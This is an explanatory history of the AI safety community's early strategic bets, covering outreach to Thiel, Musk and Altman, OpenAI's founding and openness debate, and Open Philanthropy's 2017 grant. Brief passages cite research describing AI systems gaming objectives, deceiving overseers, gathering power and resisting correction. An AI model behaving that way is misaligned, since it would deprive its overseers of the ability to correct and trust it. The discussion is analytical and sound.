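# How the AI safety community reassessed its early bets: outreach to technology leaders, OpenAI and RLHF

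## Background: bets, signs and how to date a correction

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who try to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Between about 2010 and 2022, some of its members warned technology leaders about the danger, helped fund OpenAI, and developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. They expected each of these bets to make the arrival of powerful AI safer. Some of them now think that one or more of the bets made it more dangerous by speeding up a race they had feared from the start, while others still defend what they did.

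### Who made the bets, and what they feared

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the community's oldest organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Its stated purpose was at first to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and later to reduce the risk from an unfriendly one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were key funders of this early work, and the most prominent funders in the decade after 2013 were Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

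Many people in the AI safety community came from two overlapping movements: the rationalists, who gathered around the web forum LessWrong to practise clearer reasoning, and the effective altruists, who try to work out where money and labour do the most good. The community was always small. Around 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300, on a generous count, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning.

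People in the AI safety community also helped found companies building AI. Shane Legg, an early proponent of AI safety, co-founded DeepMind, and safety researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) compared this to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists all went to the same parties. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from the research group AI Impacts, suggests as one explanation that both sides hope for a technological utopia and see AI as the best tool for getting there.

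The safety side feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, with goals that nobody had managed to align with human ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes how a system might game a badly specified objective, deceive the people overseeing it, or gather power because power helps with almost any goal. The paper calls a risk existential if it can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, which leaves no room for learning from a first failure. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026) quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might depend mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence.

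If the first such system matters that much, so do the conditions in which people build it. Alexander described the policy side's great fear as a race, in which companies or governments competing to be first would have little time for safety work beyond what makes a product function. A single team with a clear lead could study the problem at its own pace. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) had similarly wanted AI to arrive somewhat later than it otherwise would, and the leading team to be years ahead so that it could slow down near the end.

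Those two wishes can conflict, and much of the later disagreement comes from that conflict. Pressure works best on the AI companies that care about safety, so it may make them lose their lead. Alexander asked whether one would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and admitted that he had made up the dates. Someone who fears AI can still choose OpenAI, even though its date is the earliest.

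### Sign, counterfactual and differential progress

The sign of an action is whether its total effect is good or bad, regardless of its size. Bostrom reduced it to the question "Do we want more or less of it?" and suggested settling that before asking how much influence anyone has. The sign can be hard to judge. In his example, a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list, and everyone's work goes a little more smoothly. But the main effect on the world might be slightly faster progress in AI, in which case the secretary has probably made things worse.

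In the same talk he worked through a series of arguments about whether to fund nanotechnology, each reversing the conclusion of the last. Its benefits for medicine and clean energy are a reason to fund it, but the weapons it could produce are a reason not to. Somebody will build it anyway, so responsible people should be funded to get there first. But they are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. Yet nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early runs for longer, so funding should start at once. The conclusion reversed twice more before he stopped, and he saw no reason to think he had reached the end. He said the same template could fit other technologies. Several of its steps also appear in arguments about AI companies.

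A sign reassessment is a later judgment that an action thought helpful was harmful, or the reverse. It always involves comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. For example, if the recipient of a grant would have raised the same money elsewhere, the grant changed little, however well or badly the recipient later behaved.

Much of the AI safety community proposed to choose its projects by the standard of differential progress, which EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), where it was an alternative to slowing down all technology. For AI, it meant advancing safety faster than capabilities, the general abilities of the systems. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI,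 summed up the community's plan in those terms in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). But he added that the standard seems to have guided MIRI's research rather little, which matters when judging anyone by it. It seems to have gained weight later, as effective altruists brought in the habit of justifying research directly by its consequences.

The standard is hard to meet because safety work often makes systems more capable as well. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects capabilities externalities. They compare two improved versions of a hypothetical model. One scores higher on a safety measure but has the same general ability as before, while the other scores higher on both. Only the first is a clear gain, since more ability can help or harm. Training on human feedback was among their examples. Users prefer smarter models, so a method that gives users what they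 prefer can amount to making models smarter.

They advised researchers to measure the gains in both safety and general ability, and to show that the balance had improved. They did not conclude that capabilities are bad. The advice is sensible but limited, because laboratory tests do not measure how investors respond to a result, and investment is a large part of the alleged harm in the disputes over OpenAI and RLHF.

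### An invented example

Suppose the chance of catastrophe from the first AGI is 20 percent. A team invents a training method that makes models less likely to deceive people. By itself, the method lowers that chance to 19 percent. But it also makes the models more pleasant to use, which attracts customers and investors, so AGI arrives sooner. Everyone else working on safety then has less time, and each lost month adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk.

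The net reduction in risk is *B* − *c* × *a*, where *B* is the risk the method removes, *a* is the number of months of acceleration, and *c* is the risk added by each lost month. The project breaks even when *a* = *B* / *c*, which here is five months.

| Months of acceleration | Risk removed | Risk added | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (the team's estimate) | 1.0 points | 0.9 points | 19.9% |
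| 5.0 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 20.0% |
| 5.5 (what happened) | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 20.1% |

The team was wrong by one month about a date that may have been a decade away, and this was enough to turn a good project into a bad one. The method works as the team said it would. No experiment on the models would have exposed the error, because it concerned customers and investors. The example is deliberately a close call. If the team had expected one month of acceleration, its estimate could have been wrong by a factor of four and the project would still have done good.

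Most of the disagreement in real cases is about *c*. People who think it is positive usually argue that extra time is useful. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to scale up a risky technology, argues that going slowly lets people learn whether the technology is dangerous and build institutions and technical fixes while the harms are still easier to mitigate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that an extra year of delay to AI might well reduce total risk, even if other dangerous technologies keep advancing. It does not extend this conclusion to delays of hundreds or thousands of years, because those other technologies carry risks of their own.

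But *c* might also be zero or negative. A month's delay doesn't help safety if it lets a less careful developer catch up, or if it builds up an overhang, meaning unused room for fast progress, such as idle computing power, that somebody later exploits all at once. If *c* is negative, acceleration counts as a second benefit of the project. Two people can therefore agree on how much a bet sped up AI progress and still disagree about its sign.

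Formal models show the same sensitivity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing AI development under different assumptions about how productive safety research is. When safety research is a quarter as productive as in the paper's main version, a ceiling on risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, even though it sounds like the most cautious rule available. Less productive research makes the slowdown longer, and a lower risk each month can add up to a higher total risk over more months.

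### Why the sign is hard to observe

Nobody can test the effect of founding a company the way doctors test a drug, because there is only one history and no control group. The three quantities in the example are also hard to measure for different reasons. Tests on current models give some idea of *B*, but the benefit that counts is to systems nobody has built yet. Investment and release dates are evidence of acceleration, but turning them into months requires a guess about what competitors would have done. *c* is hard to measure because it describes how a shift in dates changes the odds of an event that has not happened.

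Even the arrival of AGI would not show whether a bet had raised the risk. If all goes well, the bet could still have raised it from 19 to 21 percent, since an outcome with a 21 percent chance usually does not happen.

Bostrom argued that large questions of this sort stay unstable because hardly anyone has had feedback on steering the long-term future, whereas billions of people have tried to live good lives and received plenty of feedback on how to do it. Ngo concludes that people can nearly always find a scenario in which what they already wanted to do is helpful, because there are so many ways the future could go or the past could have gone. He wrote that one argument for acceleration can never be refuted, because its defenders can always imagine a history worse than the actual one.

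Critics can imagine better histories just as freely. Under Ngo's earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, one commenter asked how he was assessing the counterfactual. Another suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than safety, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, perhaps no available route would have gone much better, and "it's not clear that mistakes were made". Ngo does not claim to be confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. He says he cannot reliably reason on that scale, and bases his criticism on the gap between what people said they would do and what they did.

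The outcome remains open. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to keep up with the rising stakes. *Have we already lost?* (2026), written by a member of the community, considers whether the community has passed the point after which events are effectively out of its control. It concludes that the community has not, but finds it telling that the question has become so hard to avoid.

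### Four dates

Dates are easier to establish than signs. For each of the three bets, four of them give a rough picture of how correction went, if correction was needed:

1. The first public objection: the earliest dated text in which somebody argued that the bet might do harm.
2. The first public admission or defence by those responsible: the earliest occasion on which the people who made the bet either granted that it may have been a mistake or answered the charge.
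3. The first change in behaviour: the earliest point at which they did something different, such as ending a grant, leaving an organisation or dropping a line of research.
4. The point of no return: the time after which nobody could have undone the bet's main effect, whatever they had come to believe.

The correction lag is the time from the bet to the first objection, to an admission, or to changed behaviour. A defence is recorded as a response but doesn't count as a correction. Because we rely on public evidence, people who doubted for years in private, or argued inside a company and lost, may look slower to change their minds than they were. The point of no return is the most subjective of the four, because it depends on a judgment about what was still reversible. For example, a funder can decline to renew a grant, but a method can't be unpublished.

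These dates need not come in the order of the list, or close together. Writing an objection takes an afternoon, and the critic is often an outsider with no power over the decision. Those responsible may have jobs, friends and years of work tied up in the bet, and in this community they were often friends with their critics too. Alexander explained that even worried people hesitated to turn on the AI companies because the companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and because open hostility might have alienated the researchers whom the community hoped to recruit. Evidence of harm may also arrive long after the argument for expecting it. By then the effect may be impossible to reverse, which is why Bostrom advised against hasty, irrevocable actions.

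Some slowness is reasonable. Because new considerations keep turning up, Bostrom also recommended changing one's estimates by less than the latest argument seems to warrant. Someone who acted on each step of his nanotechnology example would have reversed course half a dozen times and accomplished nothing.

A long gap between an objection and a change of course counts as slow correction only if the bet was a mistake. If the bet was good, the objectors were wrong, people were right to ignore them for seven years, and reversing early would have been an error. Nobody can tell from the dates whether the bet was good. A bet may also have been reasonable given what people knew when they made it, then become a bad one as circumstances changed. In that case, the delay should fairly be counted from the day they could have known better, but the two sides seldom agree on when that was.

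## 2010 to 2015: Warning technology leaders about AGI

The AI safety community's first bet was outreach to technology leaders, which needed very little money. From about 2010, people in the community told investors, founders and scientists that AGI was possible and that the first one might determine humanity's future. They hoped to win allies, research funding and, eventually, some restraint. By the end of 2015, several of the people they reached were funding or running laboratories that aimed to build AGI.

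People were worried about AI risk before any of today's prominent AI companies existed. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* is a first-hand account by someone who has been near the middle of AI-risk circles since at least 2009. But this doesn't show that the warnings led to the companies being founded. Whether they did depends on what each listener heard, what they already believed, and what they would have done anyway.

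### DeepMind and its first investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games programmer, and Shane Legg were looking for money to start DeepMind. They wanted to build AGI when most investors regarded AI as a dead end. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his biography of Hassabis. As *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm, retells it, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Legg introduced him there to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, and Thiel invested in DeepMind.

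Thiel already knew about the danger, having helped to fund Yudkowsky's institute in its early years (New Statesman, 2025; *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*). He seems to have backed DeepMind for a venture capitalist's reasons. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, he was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he had given up on investing more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed the deal, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby.

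Someone who believed that the first AGI would decide everything would be unlikely to lose interest because the idea had become popular. Judging by the *Timeline of AI safety*, Thiel also appears to have stopped donating to AI safety after 2015, and he has since said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist", so if the outreach was meant to make him cautious, it failed.

There is good evidence that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, but only weak evidence that his warnings persuaded Thiel to invest. The introduction could still have mattered a great deal, because Legg and Hassabis had already decided to build AGI but had few potential funders. Without Thiel, they might have found another backer within a year or two, once AI became fashionable, or they might have given up and taken jobs. Thiel's complaint that AI was mainstream by 2012 makes the first outcome more likely, although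 the LessWrong reviewer found that complaint bizarre.

Jaan Tallinn is a clearer case of someone acting on the warnings. He was funding work on AI risk in the same years, and he also invested in DeepMind. Unlike Thiel, he was convinced of the danger when he invested. Such an investor can hope to influence how a company behaves, but his money speeds up its work whether or not he succeeds.

DeepMind ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014, a decision that no one in the AI safety community could control. Hassabis was unenthusiastic, but he disliked fundraising and gave up a good deal of control to stop doing it. Two other people who had heard the warnings were alarmed that the laboratory Yudkowsky had helped find an investor now belonged to one of the largest companies in the world.

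### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a respectable book-length version of the warnings. It includes a fable about a flock of sparrows who plan to steal an owl egg and raise the chick as their servant. Some object that they should learn to tame an owl first, but the flock sets out to find an egg. The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* explains that Bostrom left the fable unfinished because he thinks humanity is still looking for the egg. The moral is that taming should come first, but readers also learn that an owl would be extremely useful and that the hunt is under way.

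Elon Musk read the book, called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million for research on the danger to the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation whose founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers met people who worried about AI, and published an open letter on the subject. Up to this point the outreach to Musk had worked as intended, since he was funding research to make AI safer.

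Yudkowsky later judged the conference much more harshly. On the podcast *Bankless* in 2023, as quoted on the site Quotewise, he recalled a meeting about what to do about the looming risk of AI disaster. He said it led to OpenAI, which he called "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". In his view, the problem was that nobody knew how to build advanced AI safely, but OpenAI's founders had treated it as a problem of secret elites getting hold of AI.

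That link is weaker than he made it sound. The conference began on 2 January 2015, and OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December. Sam Altman, who first proposed the laboratory to Musk in writing, did not attend the conference and made his proposal nearly five months after it. The meeting may have strengthened Musk's interest in AI, but he had another reason to be alarmed.

That source was DeepMind. Musk knew Hassabis and had invested in the company before Google bought it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message in which two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled Musk's concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". The Decoder concludes from the same correspondence that fear of Google and DeepMind drove Musk from the outset. To have that concern, Musk must already have believed that AGI was possible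 and would confer enormous power. He could have learned that from Bostrom, but he could just as well have learned it from Hassabis, who was telling investors that he intended to build AGI.

### Altman's proposal to Musk

In February 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, published a two-part blog post called *Machine intelligence*. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He said that even without malice, it might use up resources that people need while pursuing some other goal. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

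In the second part of the post, Altman asked governments to regulate. He wanted them to monitor progress, require safeguards such as computers cut off from any network, and fund groups that complied, especially those doing safety research. He wrote that the rules would ideally hold back "the bad guys" and help "the good guys" along, but he didn't explain how a regulator would tell the two apart. His reason for wanting this was that so much seemed likely to depend on the first such system.

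On 25 May, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk answered two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the exchange, which became public during Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

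A month later Altman sent Musk a plan. The laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. Altman proposed a five-person board of Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself, which would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Musk replied that he agreed on everything.

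In the same message, Altman mentioned a letter calling for regulation, which he had evidently been preparing. By June he thought it best to release the letter only after the laboratory was running, with a note that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. This was a change from February, when he had asked governments to act first.

The case that the AI safety community influenced Altman is the best documented of the four. He praised Bostrom's book in public. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, who would later lead Open Philanthropy, for reading drafts of his post. He gave particular thanks to Dario Amodei, who had been debating AI risk with Yudkowsky since 2013. *The end is nigh*, Alton's piece in the *Spectator*, quotes Altman's 2023 remark that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's influence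 must have come mostly through writing and other people, because the two men seem not to have known each other. The newsletter Smoking Robot reproduces a December 2022 post in which Yudkowsky told Altman that, as far as he could remember, they had never met.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Altman was interested in AI long before anyone warned him about it. In his blog post, he recalls being a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where a professor thought that a single algorithm might underlie all intelligence. Second, the emails were a pitch to Musk, whose fear of AI was public knowledge by May 2015, so anybody who wanted his money had reason to say they shared it. Altman published the blog post three months before the pitch, which suggests that his concern was sincere, but we can't tell from the post how much that concern motivated him.

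### How a warning becomes a reason to build

Critics of the outreach think Altman's emails show a general mechanism. Someone who hears that AGI is possible and dangerous can reason like this:

1. Nobody can stop people from building AGI.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over everything that follows.
3. The people likely to build it first are careless, or want power.
4. I would be more careful.
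5. So I should build it before they do.

The claim that being first to AGI would matter so much came from the AI safety community, and Yudkowsky had been making a version of it since at least 2008. Google became the rival when it bought DeepMind. Altman added the belief that nobody could prevent AGI, though many of the people who gave the warnings would have agreed with him. Most founders already believe they would be more careful than their competitors.

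In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described reasoning about the 2026 AI race that closely resembles the reasoning in the 2015 emails. He compared a nationalist American entrepreneur with Scott Alexander, who wanted to leave room for the more careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to work on safety. Their tones differed sharply, but Buterin saw no practical difference between their plans. In his view, both argue that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore hurry. He had only medium confidence in this view.

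The problem with this reasoning is that any founder can use it. DeepMind's founders also considered themselves the careful ones, and Legg had been an early proponent of AI safety, but OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind as a reckless rival. Each new laboratory then gives the next founder another competitor to beat.

The choice of audience probably made this worse. Most people who hear that AGI might end the world dismiss the warning, or worry but do nothing. The community warned people who had built large companies by ignoring advice that something was impossible. If only a few listeners respond to such a warning by trying to build AGI first, they would likely be founders and venture capitalists, who also have the money to try.

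OpenAI was meant to calm the race to build AGI, but its early correspondence shows it competing with DeepMind for staff within weeks. On 22 November 2015, Brockman told Musk that he hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning, whoever did the work. Nineteen days later, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers, and asked whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped".

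None of this proves that the warning was necessary, since an ambitious person may also want to build AGI for profit, curiosity or fame. But the warning adds a moral reason, which can attract people who would never have joined for the money. In December 2015, when DeepMind was trying to hire OpenAI's first recruits, Altman told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side.

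### Verdicts on the outreach, 2021 to 2026

Yudkowsky has said that he despaired of OpenAI as soon as it launched in 2015, but he gave that account years later. By 2021 he was publicly attacking the launch, writing that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that the net effect of everything else OpenAI's founders had done in their lives was negligible compared with their part in that harm.

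His verdict covered only the people who started OpenAI, but others extended it to those who had warned them. In an interview the same year, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described an argument by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI progress overall. Berger thought well-meaning people could have done harm this way, by drawing attention to a risk, and he had not seen the effective altruist community grapple with that possibility much. He did not say that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly bad.

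Altman made the claim more bluntly in February 2023, writing that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many of them in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone thought the subject respectable. Altman was there at the time, but he wasn't a neutral witness. Yudkowsky had been accusing companies like Altman's of endangering everyone, and the compliment made Yudkowsky partly responsible for those companies. Altman also regarded acceleration as an achievement. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, recalls Altman's view that Yudkowsky deserved a Nobel Prize.

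ChatGPT's success spread the charge further. When Akash shared Alexander's criticism of OpenAI on the EA Forum in 2023, one commenter wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race", leaving "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", though these are substantial. By 2026 Ngo was using the term "pessimization" for producing the opposite of one's stated goals, although his main examples come from the research that followed.

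In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference, was bringing AI researchers together and paying for safety work. In 2023 it turned from winning over the laboratories to opposing their plans, publishing an open letter that called for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems. This was not an admission that the earlier approach had done harm, because someone can believe both that it was right to talk to AI developers in 2015 and that it was time to stop them in 2023.

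### The case for having warned them

The best defence of the outreach is that the laboratories would have been built without it. Brockman's notes on hiring from February 2016 show that OpenAI was competing with Facebook, which was paying one researcher about $800,000 a year, and Google, which was paying another about $765,000, most of it in stock. These companies already valued neural networks without any prompting from Bostrom. On this view, the AI safety community overestimates its influence when it takes the blame. Few people at the large technology companies or in academic computer science had heard its arguments, and companies were investing because of research results.

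That is a good argument about AI in general but a weaker one about AGI. A company can spend heavily on image recognition and advertising without trying to build AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI made AGI their explicit purpose when it was still embarrassing to talk about, and both had connections to the AI safety community from the beginning. Without them, the large companies would probably have moved towards AGI later, as their systems improved, though nobody knows how much later.

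Another part of the defence concerns who might have led the AI laboratories without this outreach. One possibility is someone like Mark Zuckerberg, who in 2016 called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would always serve people "unless we really mess something up". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives another example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If people like these had led every laboratory, no industry leader would have been telling governments that the technology might kill everyone. Governments can dismiss that warning much more easily when it comes from outsiders than when it comes from the people building the systems. On this argument, leaders who give the warning have made a halt more likely, even if they reject one themselves.

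Alexander mainly wanted to answer the accusation that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. His evidence about Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, is strong. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others, in an exchange whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as more of them joined in. Altman's blog post from February 2015 also supports Alexander's case, since he wrote it before OpenAI existed.

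This shows that the fears were not a marketing invention, but it doesn't show whether the outreach did more good than harm. Critics of the outreach also believe the fears were sincere, and they argue that fear of AGI led people to build it. If Amodei and Altman had been cynics, the warnings could hardly have influenced them, and the AI safety community would bear less responsibility for what they did.

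Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The outreach mattered less if the leaders of the laboratories would eventually have become worried without it. The survey is only limited evidence of that, because it came a decade after *Superintelligence* and some of the researchers may have been worried because the outreach had reached them too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most famous scientists to raise the alarm, did not devote themselves to the issue until 2023. If AI leaders had followed the same timetable, they would have started worrying about eight years later than Altman did, after they had built their companies.

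The value of those eight years depends on what worried leaders do differently. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed that OpenAI avoid a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, whose account Alexander takes from the *New Yorker*, Brockman kept coming back to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. By 2026 Amodei was publicly calling for companies to coordinate and slow down, including the one he was by then running.

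## 2015 to 2017: Funding OpenAI, and the first objections

On 11 December 2015, Altman, Musk and their co-founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a return for anyone. It would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The donors were Altman, Musk, Brockman, Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

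In June, Altman had told Musk that safety should be a first-class requirement, but the word "safety" does not appear in the announcement. One sentence mentions the damage that human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. The founders put more weight on distribution. They wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and to spread as broadly and evenly as possible.

### The argument over openness

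Musk and Altman explained this emphasis in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. They feared that one company or person would control an AI vastly more powerful than any human, so they wanted many different people and companies to have AIs. Levy asked whether that would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that humanity already restrains its bad actors because most people are good, and that many AIs would probably restrain them too. He thought the worst case was a single dominant AI that went wrong or was controlled by a bad actor, with nothing to counteract it.

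Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander quoted this interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, and argued that the founders were worried about the wrong threat. He would count it as a victory if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence, even Dr. Evil. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who is faster because he skips the tests and just wants to finish first. The hope had always been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to have time for safety work. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

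Alexander said this argument assumes a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to something far beyond people in perhaps a month. If progress is slow, there will be many roughly equal AIs and plenty of time to correct them, and he agreed that OpenAI's approach made most sense in that case. The argument also assumes that the control problem is hard, meaning that a powerful AI may not do what its builders intended and may resist their attempts to fix it.

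He also doubted that openness would bring much benefit. If a company used AI to become too powerful, he expected the government to break it up or regulate it. Only an AI that became more powerful than the government before anyone noticed could escape this. That would be a hard takeoff, the scenario in which publishing is most dangerous. I think this is the weakest part of his argument, because it relies on governments acting in time against a company that everyone may depend on by then.

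Alexander hoped that the founders either knew something he didn't or had made a simple error, because people like them "don't let errors go uncorrected for long". They did reconsider openness quickly, but only in private. On 2 January 2016, Hassabis sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded it to Sutskever, who summarised Alexander's argument accurately and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the name meant everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's reply while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk*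 (2026) includes Hassabis's original message.

So the founders had accepted a good part of the objection 22 days after the launch and 16 days after Alexander published it, though outsiders couldn't know this. By the time of the 2017 grant, OpenAI had published a version of this position on its mission page, saying that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

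Bostrom analysed the question at greater length in a 2016 paper on the strategic implications of openness. He distinguished between openness about safety techniques, goals, capabilities, science and source code. He thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, and that sharing science and code looked mostly beneficial in the short term. But close to the arrival of advanced AI, sharing them could shrink the leader's advantage until no laboratory could delay for safety without losing the race. Openness also makes a monopoly less likely, and if it brings AI sooner, more people alive today will live to benefit. The answer therefore depends partly on how much weight one gives to the present generation compared with all future ones.

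He also pointed out that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their research and had released some of their code, so OpenAI's policy was less unusual than its name suggested. The AI safety community was also divided over openness. In *Clopen AI*, a survey of the debate for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) thought that people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI.

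The best reply to Alexander came from Hibbard (2016). *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* argued that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If so, someone who downloaded the plans would still need a great deal of money to carry them out. When OpenAI's founders tried to calculate in early 2017 how much computing power AGI would take, they too concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year. AI has also improved so far through a long series of intermediate systems, not in one month. Alexander was right that an unconditional promise to publish would be reckless, but published plans mattered less than he feared, and access to capital mattered more.

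### Open Philanthropy buys a seat on the board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whom Altman had suggested for OpenAI's board in 2015. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger arrangement, which let OpenAI spend the money on anything.

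Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably be beneficial in itself, but wrote in its published reasoning that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, and above all on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research.

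Open Philanthropy's argument for wanting influence was roughly that work on AI risk matters most if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and that in that case the organisations at the forefront of research would shape events far more than those that only study the risks. Its technical advisers considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two that best combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI with leading research and top researchers. Open Philanthropy thought a funder close to one of them could help make work on safety respectable, improve careers in it, and react to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

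The announcement also disclosed existing close ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication. These ties meant that OpenAI employees were among the experts Open Philanthropy relied on when it identified the leading laboratories. This does not show that the judgment was wrong, and the AI safety community was so small that a funder could hardly have found expert advisers without connections to the field.

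Open Philanthropy listed Alexander's post among its sources, so its staff knew the objection to openness. They wrote that they had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at its launch, and that broad distribution might prove to be a promising strategy or the opposite. OpenAI's more recent statements had reassured them, and they were no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

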